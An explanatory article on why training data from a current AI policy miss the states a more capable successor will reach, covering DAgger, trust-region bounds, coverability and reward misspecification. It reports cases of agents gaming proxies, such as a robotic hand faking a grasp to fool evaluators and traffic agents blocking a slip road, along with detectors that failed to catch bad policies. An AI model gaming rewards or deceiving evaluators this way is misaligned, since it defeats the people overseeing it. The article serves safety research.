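# Why training on the deployment distribution cannot cover the states a more capable policy will reach

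## What is the deployment distribution, and why does it depend on the policy?

The deployment distribution of an AI system is the range of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. A program that only labels photographs has little effect on which photograph it receives next. But when an AI agent moves objects, runs code, sends messages or spends money, each action helps determine which situation comes next, so two agents that start in the same place with different skills will soon face different situations.

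Developers train and test an agent on situations they have collected, mostly from the agent they already have. The next agent may be more capable, and this data may not prepare it for the situations it will bring about. Whether it does is hardest to determine when nobody can safely try those situations beforehand, especially with an AI that holds real power or helps build its own successors.

### States, policies and resets

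*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a household robot that learns to clean a flat. At each moment the robot is in a state, which is the situation in which it chooses an action, including what it can do from there. The state includes the robot's position, the object in its gripper and the doors it can open. Rolling forward and turning a handle are actions. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state.

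An episode is one cleaning run from start to finish. After each episode comes a reset, in which someone puts the robot, the furniture and the dirt back where they began, so mistakes don't carry over to the next episode. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a numerical reward, relies heavily on resets. Sharma and colleagues say they usually happen every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of operation.

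The owner of the flat wants a well-kept home. Nobody can write that as a formula, so the designers instead reward a measurable proxy, such as the share of the floor with nothing lying on it.

The state distribution of a policy records how often each state turns up while that policy is the one acting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

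Here π is the policy, *s* is a state and *t* is the time step. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor in front makes the frequencies add up to one. The probability on the right depends on the policy, so changing the policy changes the distribution, even if the flat stays the same.

### Where a shift comes from

Some differences between training and use have nothing to do with the agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. They distinguish such differences from auto-induced distributional shift, which an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Agent-induced distribution shift extends this idea slightly to include changes in the agent's capabilities. Such shift can be desirable. For example, a collision alarm that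 works changes its own data by preventing collisions, and reinforcement learning normally encourages an agent to move towards states with high reward.

An agent's errors can change the data it encounters. If the cleaning robot knocks a cup off the table and breaks it, the robot then has to deal with shards, which appear in no recording of flawless cleaning. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), Shaik and Venkataraman observed simulated robot arms making a similar error, pushing objects over a table edge and out of reach.

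A policy can also learn to reach states it couldn't reach before. Once the robot can unlock the door, it will regularly work in the room behind it.

The policy's surroundings also respond to it. A family with a good cleaning robot may stop picking things up. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate ones away, so the recommendation system ends up serving a different public. The system's measured performance may even rise, because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

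As a policy improves, the shift caused by errors tends to shrink, because a better policy usually drops fewer cups, but the shift caused by new options grows. A more capable policy, meaning one that can reliably reach states an earlier policy reached rarely or never, is therefore hard to handle for any method that relies on practice to remove mistakes.

### The locked door

Suppose training goes in rounds. In round *n*, the developers run policy *n*, record the states it visits, and use the record to train policy *n*+1. The training data therefore follow the state distribution of policy *n*, but whether policy *n*+1 is safe depends on the states that it will visit itself.

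An identity that Achiam and colleagues use makes the mismatch exact. For a safety cost *C*, the change in expected total cost from one policy to the next is

$$J_C(\pi_{n+1}) - J_C(\pi_n) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{n+1}},\;a\sim\pi_{n+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_n}(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the extra cost of taking action *a* once in state *s* and then going back to the old policy. The average is over the states the new policy visits, but the developers have samples only from the old one. Tangri and Calliess (2026) state in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that no one can calculate the reward or cost of a different policy from the current policy's trajectories alone.

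Algorithms of this family get around the obstacle by using the old state distribution in place of the new one and keeping each update small. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can then exceed its limit by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)², where δ caps the average change in the policy and ε is the largest expected extra cost in any state, visited or not. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the expected extra cost is tiny in every state, and data from policy *n* cannot establish that for rooms policy *n* has never entered.

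Now put numbers on the flat. Behind a locked door is a study with loose manuscript pages all over the floor. Policy *n* gets the door open in 1 of 100,000 episodes, more or less by accident. The developers run 10,000 training episodes. The chance that not one of them contains the study is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

The developers therefore have no data on the study in nine cases out of ten. They would need about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of at least one visit. Policy *n*+1 opens the door in 9 of 10 episodes, so another 10,000 episodes would include about 9,000 visits, compared with an average of 0.1 under the old policy.

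Suppose also that both policies, once inside the study, do what the proxy rewards and put the pages in the bin. The old robot then destroys a manuscript in one run out of 100,000, and a tester who passed it made no mistake about that robot. The new robot destroys a manuscript in nine runs out of ten. It behaves no worse inside the study, but it goes there 90,000 times as often. Formal measures of coverage build on ratios of this kind.

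### "Then train it again"

An obvious reply is that the gap between the two distributions lasts only one round. On this view, once the policy can open the door, the next round of training data contains thousands of visits to the study, and the designers see the manuscripts in the bin and correct the reward.

This reply is often right. If the robot gets better at the lock by practising on this very door, its success rate has to pass through one in a thousand and one in ten before it reaches nine in ten, and every success along the way adds the study to the record. Small updates make the climb slower still. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) gives evidence that the data can expand as a policy reaches new states. Its method, ORCHID, retrains a robot policy in repeated rounds. The spread of starting situations from which the robot could complete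 a task, measured as an area on a compressed map of states, grew from 79.7 before any self-training to 85.6, 90.7 and 94.5 after one, two and three rounds.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, the skill may come from elsewhere. A robot that has practised on other locks, or runs on a larger network, can already be able to open this door when it first reaches it, so there is no gradual improvement to learn from. Second, data collected by a policy stop covering the states it no longer visits. In a small experiment in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), an agent that had found the best behaviour for its four training settings went on training almost entirely on the states that behaviour visits, and it did not consistently cope when the background colour changed. A variant that began each episode with random exploration did significantly better. The experimenters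 conjecture that the narrow data made the first agent overfit to the colour.

Still, a delay in training on a new state is tolerable unless the training environment lacks that state, the first visit has irreversible consequences, or nobody can judge the policy's behaviour there.

**The training environment lacks the state.** If the robot trains in a mock-up where the study door is painted on the wall, its data will never include the study, however good it gets at opening locks. Designers can start episodes inside a room instead of waiting for the robot to find its own way in. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports manipulation tasks in which policies trained from the original starting points never learned to reach the goal from farther away, while policies whose starting points changed during training did. But designers have to build the room first. That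 is easier than building most of the things that Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, say training environments may leave out: adversaries, other agents, tasks too complicated for overseers to evaluate efficiently, and reward mechanisms that a system can manipulate.

Waiting for data on a new state means waiting until the policy visits it, and that first visit may do irreversible harm. Shaik and Venkataraman measured how often a simulated arm ended in a state from which it could not recover as they moved its targets closer to the table edge. Without resets, that share rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero when they fitted a shelf within reach below the edge, although objects left the table just as often. The rise therefore came from the loss being permanent and had little to do with the difficulty of the task. A simulator can put a lost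 object back, but no one can restore the only copy of a manuscript once it is destroyed.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and in effect try all possible behaviours. Exploring more does not solve the problem. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under an assumption about the available rewards, an agent that explores enough to become optimal in the long run must try everything over and over, so it is either destroyed or loses the ability to reach its own destruction. Plaut and colleagues let their agent ask a mentor which action to take. Under certain conditions, this keeps the total risk near the mentor's own while the questions become rare, but the mentor has to know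 what good behaviour in the new state looks like.

**Nobody can judge behaviour there.** The robot may visit the study every day and the designers may have hours of video, but the video is useless for training if they cannot tell the worthless pages from the valuable ones. Ji and colleagues give the example of an AI system that plans a city, where many faults may show only after long use. They also describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. It appeared to be holding the ball, so the human evaluators gave it credit. The data covered this state, but the evaluators' judgements were wrong, and collecting more of them in the same way would have reinforced the behaviour.

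### Which gaps matter

It is very probably true that no training data can ever cover every state, but this claim is much stronger than the one these cases support, and taken alone it is not much of a worry. Plaut comes close to it in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, writing that covering every deployment scenario "seems impossible" for sufficiently general environments, and that because the world keeps changing, an agent may meet situations that did not exist during training. But a new state can differ only slightly from those in training. Photograph classifiers are routinely used on pictures they haven't seen, and a sock ten centimetres to the left of where it lay in training is, strictly speaking, a new state.

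The important claim is that the data contain few or none of the states in which failure does serious harm. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat a proxy as both a measure of error and the data distribution over which that error is averaged. They imagine two driving models, A and B, that learn to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than B but handles rare hazards much worse. Because hazards are so rare, A can get the better average score despite being a catastrophically worse driver. They propose a separate requirement for hazards, with its own data and pass mark, so that better performance on wide roads cannot make up for a failure on hazards.

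For the flat, this would mean a separate test in the study, which the designers should certainly run if they know about the study. But the remedy covers only what is on the list of requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of requirements that capture what people want as an open problem. The states that today's policy cannot reach are also likely to include many where a mistake would be serious, because passwords, spending limits and access rights tend to protect things that somebody would be sorry to lose.

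Even then, a gap in coverage does harm only if behaviour fails to generalise, meaning that the policy acts badly in the state it has never seen. A robot that had learned in the other rooms to ask before throwing away paper would be safe in the study on its first visit. In Plaut's contrasting example, a robot learns to make coffee on a surface that is always free of clutter, then finds a vase on it. The training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut also discusses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped over walls and dodged enemies as well as before, but it ran past the coin and stopped at the right-hand wall.

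A policy can therefore reach an unfamiliar state without behaving badly in it, and the manuscript is lost only when it does both. Recent results differ on how often bad behaviour follows. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety training carried over to new tasks and new scopes of permission, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that a training stage meant to instil good motives generalised inconsistently to behaviour that the trainers could not demonstrate.

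## Does training on a policy's own experience close the gap?

The simplest way to train the cleaning robot is to have a skilled person steer it around the flat, then train a network to predict what that person did in each state. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. None of the training data come from the robot's own runs, and engineers began collecting data from those runs because of the way behaviour cloning fails.

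### Small errors compound

A robot trained on recordings of a human operator copies the operator slightly wrongly and eventually gets wedged against a chair leg, which never happens when the operator is in control. It has no recording of how to back out, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) bounds how far a learner's states can drift from the expert's. The bound weights each disagreement between learner and expert by the number of steps still to come, so in a 100-step task a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last.

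Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on the resulting cost. Let a task last *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states. If *J* is the expected total cost and π* is the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The learner has *T* chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε. After a mistake it may not recover for the rest of the task, and so incur the maximum loss at each of up to *T* steps. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss can reach *T*²ε = 100, which is the most possible in 100 steps, so a learner that is right 99% of the time in training has no performance guarantee.

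Quadratic growth is the worst case, and errors grow more slowly in many tasks, but it does occur. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the one before, along with a formula for the expected number of mistakes. For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not compound.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the robot it would go like this:

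1. A person steers the robot, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy steers the robot itself, and the developers record the states it gets into, including the one against the chair leg.
3. The person labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
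5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the person can also take over some of the steering, because a poor first policy wastes time in states that later policies won't visit.

The gain comes from measuring ε on the learner's own states. Let *u* be the most that a single deviation can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

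$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

The theorem for DAgger itself adds a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, and it defines ε as the error of the best single policy in hindsight, averaged over the states from all rounds. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural network training does not usually meet.

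With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01 again, if the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of one step, *u* is 1 and the main term of the bound is 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. But if the robot can roll down the stairs and break, even a perfect driver who takes over afterwards incurs the full cost at every remaining step, so *u* can be 100. The main term is then 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, the same as for cloning. To bring it back to 1, the error rate would have to fall to one in ten thousand. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this worst case for an earlier method with the same bound.

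In the DAgger paper's best-known experiment, a simple controller learned to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track floating in space. A controller trained only to copy a human expert did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and never did after 15. But this was a favorable case, because the game reset the kart to the middle of the track after every fall, which limited the harm from any one mistake.

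In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed what to do right next to one. Players trained with DAgger reached those positions in their own runs and learned to get unstuck.

### The same repair for coding agents

Language model agents have a broader form of this problem. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, point out that a coding agent's state includes its whole history, so its earlier reasoning can be as unfamiliar as the code it has damaged. They start each task with a student model and switch to an expert model at a random turn.

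*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of DAgger on models that repair real software. At each turn, either the student or a larger teacher was chosen at random to act, with the teacher's share falling as training went on. The teacher labelled every state, whichever model acted. On 466 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% after this training, compared with 22.9% after copying the teacher's own successful runs and 11.2% before either. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, 23.4% and 7.7%, respectively.

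Their measurements also show the compounding. They let the smaller student act alone and measured how far its choices diverged from the teacher's in the states it reached. With plain copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as the student trained on more of the teacher's data. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

On-policy distillation, which trains only on the student's own states, scored 23.4% and 26.2%, below DAgger at both sizes. In this method, the student takes every action and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token (a word or part of a word) that the student writes. Li, Qiang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the early rounds, when a weak student's runs often fail before reaching any state worth learning from.

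### Whose states does the average run over?

On-policy reinforcement learning needs only a reward, whereas DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every state the learner visits. The policy acts, the reward scores the result, and an update makes the better-scoring actions more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce policies that surpass any available teacher, and those policies are the most likely to reach new states.

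The identity given earlier for safety costs is a form of the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove for rewards. The extra cost of an action becomes an extra reward, called the advantage. From here on, *J* is the expected total reward, π the old policy and π′ the new one. To see why the lemma holds, let *V*(*s*) be the reward the old policy can expect from state *s* onwards. Follow a run of the new policy and add up the advantages, step by step:

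$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - V(s_0)$$

The *V* terms in the middle each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This leaves the new policy's average reward per run minus the old policy's. The result is exact, but it requires runs by the new policy, and the developers only have runs by the old one. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch".

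Reweighting the old data would not reliably close the gap. In the example of the locked study, each old visit would have to count about 90,000 times, and nine samples out of ten would contain no visits to reweight.

On-policy learning can even make its own data worse. Kakade and Langford give a two-state example in which improving the policy in one state reduces visits to the other. The share of time spent in the second state fell from one in five to as low as one in ten million, and progress stalled because further improvement depended on visiting that state. They propose restarting the learner from a wider range of states, which is a form of exploration and requires that the learner can be reset.

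### What small steps guarantee

The usual way round the mismatch, as before, is to average over the old policy's states and keep each update small. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, work out how small. Let *L* be the estimate of the new policy's reward that the old states give. If α is the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any state, and *M* is the size of the largest advantage, then

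$$J(\pi') \ge L(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

With γ at 0.99, the penalty is 39,600·α²·*M*, while the estimated gain is at most 200·α·*M*, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once α is above about 0.005. Improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the policy shifts no more than about half a percent of its probability in any state.

Schulman and colleagues concede that steps of the size the theory recommends would be "very small", so their practical algorithm instead limits the average change in the policy over the states the old policy visits. This works well in simulation, where the algorithm trained policies to swim, hop and walk. Achiam and colleagues report that steps of this kind usually bring steady improvement.

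A limit on the average change in behaviour constrains the robot much more in the corridor than in the study behind the locked door. The robot visits the corridor all the time, and it must first act differently there to reach the study more often. *TeamTR* (2026) proves that a limit on average change also limits the shift in how often states occur. But inside the study the robot's behaviour can change completely, because it almost never enters that room and changes there add almost nothing to the average. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, no limit on the average change, however tight, implies a limit on the largest change.

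They also show that the classical guarantee becomes weak for long outputs. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a tiny change per token, the bound on the estimation error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their improved bounds reduce this to 4.1 in the most favourable example they tabulate, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

Common practice is even looser. Proximal Policy Optimization, the standard algorithm for language models, checks only the ratio of the sampled token's new probability to its old one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples with a typical limit of a 20% change. A token's rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 exceeds the limit although it moves less than 1% of the total probability, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the limit although it moves 19%.

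All of these limits apply to one update at a time. *Muesli* (2021) includes a bound on the distance between the old and new state distributions, 2αγ/(1−γ), on a scale where 2 means no overlap. With α at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, one update can move the distribution by 0.198, enough to shift about a tenth of all visits to new states. After eleven such updates the total passes 2, so the bound no longer rules out a policy that shares no states with the original policy. Limits on probability ratios also compound. If an action's probability can grow by at most 20% per update, it can still rise from 1 in 100,000 to 9 in 10 after 63 updates.

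The developers make small updates and collect new data after each one, or every few, so the data stays fairly close to the policy they train with it. But everything they learned about an earlier policy, including the results of the tests it passed, goes out of date.

### A state-distribution study of language models

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that the source of the states also matters in language-model post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A state here is the prompt plus what the model has written so far. Nie separates the source of the states from the source of the teaching signal. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples, takes both from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning takes states from the model's own answers and the signal from a reward. On-policy distillation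 also uses the model's own states, but takes the signal from a teacher model.

Nie trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured forgetting on two other tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. One fine-tuning run was mild, while a "stress" run used aggressive settings meant to provoke forgetting. Each resulting model then served as a teacher for on-policy distillation.

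| Training | Source of states | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| Mild fine-tuning | Dataset | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 |
| Stress fine-tuning | Dataset | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Distillation from mild model | Own answers | 0.512 | 0.290 | 0.434 |
| Distillation from stress model | Own answers | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |
| Reinforcement learning | Own answers | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 |

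The student of the damaged model beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie's explanation is that the teacher's local guidance was still useful, and the student received it in the states it reached itself instead of following the teacher into bad ones. The amount of drift from the base model did not explain the difference. By Nie's main measure, the teacher and student had drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), yet the teacher kept about 83% of its scores on the two other tests and the student kept about 95%.

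This result is suggestive, but it comes from a small study by one independent researcher, without error bars. Mild fine-tuning on fixed data matched or beat every on-policy method on all three tests, so training on a policy's own states does not guarantee better results. The training signal also mattered, as the student's GSM8K score collapsed to 0.040 when the teacher gave advice on only one token at a time. A damaged teacher is also easy to beat. None of the tests put a model in a situation that only a more capable model could reach, so the study provides little evidence about that part of the problem.

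### Back to the locked study

Training on a policy's own experience teaches it to recover from the errors it currently makes. When the robot wedges itself, the wedged state enters the data, and a person or a reward can then be used to train it to back out. The kart and the coding agents are good evidence for this, at least where a mistake ruins only one attempt.

The current robot will probably never enter the study in 10,000 episodes, so with DAgger nobody would label any pages there. The robot could still have a very low error rate on the states it does visit, and the guarantee would be correct for that robot. A later robot's data will include the study, but if that robot throws away the only copy of a manuscript, an expert who then takes over cannot recover it, so *u* is large in this case.

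DAgger also depends on a person who can say what the policy should do in the states it reaches. A robot that imitates a person mostly reaches states that people reach too, so someone can usually provide the right action. A robot that has learned from rewards may reach states its designers have never had to think about, where the proxy reward is the only measure of what it does.

Small steps do not help when developers replace policy *n* with a bigger network, or with one that has practised on other locks. The new policy differs greatly from policy *n* from the start, and none of the bounds above is useful for a change that large. To collect data on the study beforehand, developers would need to send today's robot through doors it has no reason to try.

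## How much exploration would cover policies the learner has not yet become?

DAgger and small-step updates use only the states that the current policy happens to visit. A learner can also seek out other states on purpose. Exploration theory addresses how much exploration this requires, and it contains the best formal argument that developers can gather data for policies they don't have yet. Under the theory's assumptions, the amount of exploration needed depends on how much the possible policies differ in which states they visit, and hardly at all on the total number of states.

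### Concentrability and coverability

Let μ be the distribution of the training data, and let Π be the class of all policies the learner might end up with. For each policy π, let *d* now stand for the chance that π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *h* of an episode. The concentrability of the data is the largest ratio between what some policy does and what the data contain:

$$C_{\text{conc}}(\mu)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{h,s,a}\;\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

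In the flat with the locked study, the old robot ends 1 in 100,000 episodes in the study, and the new one ends 9 in 10 there. If we count only the room in which an episode ends, the old robot's data have a concentrability of 90,000 for this pair of policies.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define coverability as the lowest concentrability that any single data distribution could achieve for the whole class. They prove that it equals a simple sum:

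$$C_{\text{cov}}=\min_{\mu}C_{\text{conc}}(\mu)=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

To see why, suppose no ratio may exceed *C*. The data must then give each state-action pair a share of at least 1/*C* times the highest frequency that any policy gives it. The shares sum to one, so *C* must be at least the sum of these highest frequencies. Data distributed in proportion to them achieve this minimum.

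For the two robots, the highest frequency of episodes ending in the study is 0.9, and the highest for the rest of the flat is 0.99999, so coverability is about 1.9. Data in which 47% of episodes end in the study would achieve that value. Good data for both robots could exist, but the old robot's record is about 47,000 times worse than the best possible data.

### Exploring without knowing where to look

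Nobody knows the best data distribution in advance. Xie and colleagues prove that a learner can do without it, using an existing algorithm called GOLF:

1. The learner keeps a set of candidate value functions, which are predictions of future reward, that fit the data so far.
2. It picks the candidate that predicts the most reward from the starting state.
3. It acts on that candidate's predictions for one episode.
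4. It adds the episode to the data and drops any candidates that no longer fit.

This learner enters an untried room because some surviving candidate still predicts a high reward there. It then either finds the reward or eliminates the candidate.

Let *T* be the number of episodes, *H* the number of steps in each, |*F*| the number of candidates at the start and δ the accepted chance of failure. If no episode can earn more than 1, then a policy drawn at random from those the learner ran falls short of the best one, on average, by at most a constant times

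$$H\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(TH|F|/\delta)\,\log T}{T}}$$

The number of states does not appear. To keep the shortfall the same while coverability doubles, the learner needs roughly twice as many episodes.

The proof bounds how often the learner visits new pairs of states and actions. Xie and colleagues treat a pair as new until the learner's accumulated chance of having visited it passes a threshold. At any given step of the episode, the expected number of visits to new pairs is at most twice the coverability, however long training lasts. Once a pair is no longer new, a good fit to the data limits the error there.

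This would solve the locked-study problem in many cases. The robot would try the door on purpose, without an expert or any prior knowledge of the room behind it. This would work even though the current policy almost never gets in, as long as some policy in the class can.

Algorithms like GOLF normally take too much computation to run, as Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023) point out in *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from*. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) gives the first computationally efficient algorithms for environments with low coverability. These algorithms can also explore before anyone has chosen a reward, and the data they collect can be used for whatever reward the designers later choose.

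### Fifty rooms

Suppose the flat has *K* locked rooms, and for each room some policy in the class always ends up there. The highest frequency for each room is 1, so coverability is *K*. The best data distribution puts 1/*K* of the episodes in each room, so a policy that always goes to the same room visits it *K* times as often as the room appears in the data.

Reliability matters as much as the number of rooms. Fifty rooms add only 0.0005 to coverability if no policy in the class can open any of their doors more than once in 100,000 episodes, but they add 45 if the best policy for each door succeeds nine times in ten. Each option that becomes reliable adds nearly 1 to coverability, and the data needed grow in proportion.

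For separate rooms this growth is manageable, since going from 50 rooms to 100 only doubles the exploration needed. But options can also multiply with each step. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each of six steps, and every sequence leads to a different end state, coverability is a million.

However, Xie and colleagues prove that coverability does not rise when each underlying state can produce many different images, or when parts of the surroundings change regardless of what the agent does. For example, sunlight moving across the floor gives the robot's camera many new images without adding to the exploration the robot needs.

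### What the theorem takes for granted

Coverability is calculated for a class of policies that the developers fix before training. If the successor runs on a larger network that can represent policies outside this class, it may reach rooms that the calculation left out. The developers then have to recalculate coverability and collect new data.

The theorem also needs a condition called completeness: for every candidate prediction of reward from the next step onwards, the prediction it implies one step earlier must also be a candidate. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds without this condition. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that much weaker assumptions are not enough. Li's learner has only a class of policies, with no guarantee that the best policy is among them. In one such setting, coverability is constant, yet every algorithm needs a number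 of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even if it can try any action in any state.

The sum includes only states that policies can reach in the training environment. Coverability can therefore be low, and the theorem can hold, even if that environment is a mock-up that leaves out the study.

In the theorem, every episode resets to the same starting state. With 50 rooms there are 50 first visits, and the bound of twice the coverability allows up to 100 visits on which the robot may still act wrongly. Each of these visits loses at most 1, the maximum reward for an episode. The bound has no term for a loss that a reset can't undo. This kind of exploration would bring such a loss sooner, because the learner heads for rooms it knows little about. Theorems on dangerous exploration deal with this case separately.

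### Small reward errors and large losses

The discussion so far assumes that the learner sees the true reward in every state it visits. In practice, the reward often comes from a model trained on human ratings, which can look accurate on the training data but be badly wrong in the states the next policy visits.

Suppose a normal cleaning run is worth 0.5 and the reward model is right about everything outside the study. It gives a score of 1 to a run that clears the study floor, but the true value is 0 because the manuscript is in the bin. The reward model's average error on the old robot's data is 0.00001. A robot that clears the study in nine runs out of ten scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.5 for one that stays out, so training favours it even though its true average is 0.05. Its regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, is 0.45, or 90% of the available reward.

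How much error can the data hide? Amortila and colleagues prove an inequality that gives an answer. They use it to control errors in predictions of future reward, but it holds for any bounded quantity *g* that is never negative, so *g* can also be the size of a reward model's error. Let *p* be the mixture of policies that gathered the data. Without a small correction term for states that are hard to reach,

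$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\;\le\;2\sqrt{\Psi(p)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{p}[g^2]}$$

Here Ψ is a less strict measure than concentrability. It averages the ratio over the states each policy visits, rather than taking the worst ratio, and then takes the highest average across policies.

Ψ is about 81,000 for the old robot's data, so guaranteeing an average reward error of at most 0.1 under the new robot would require a mean squared error below 1 in 32 million on those data. With an even mixture of data from both robots, Ψ is about 1.8, and a mean squared error of 1 in 730 would be enough. The mistake about the study would also be obvious in the mixed data, since nearly half of the runs would contain it.

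If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, its regret is at most the average reward error under that policy plus the average reward error under the truly best policy. Low error on the training data therefore guarantees low regret only if the data cover both policies well.

### Sudden failures as agents get stronger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when more capable agents are trained on a flawed reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained separate agents on each proxy, mostly varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

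For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents grew stronger. In four of these, it fell abruptly at a size where the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively. In one task, which was to help cars merge onto a motorway, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to make room, but the average journey took longer because some cars never got on.

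Tests on the smaller agents would have given little warning, because the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues note that this correlation depends on the states a policy visits, and they found it was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of their three detectors performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks.

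Pan and colleagues used small networks and chose the flaws in the rewards themselves. Four of the proxies did no harm at any network size they tried, and in the Atari game larger agents often did better on the true score as well. Stopping a car takes little skill, so the smaller networks could presumably have done it too. A tester who deliberately explored odd behaviour with a small network might therefore have found the blocked slip road before training led a larger one to it.

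### Does training reach what the base model never samples?

The same issue arises for language models, where researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. If it only does the latter, developers could preview the trained model by sampling the model many times before reinforcement learning, but no amount of sampling would be enough if it also creates new abilities.

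Most of the evidence comes from tasks with an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of software tests. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

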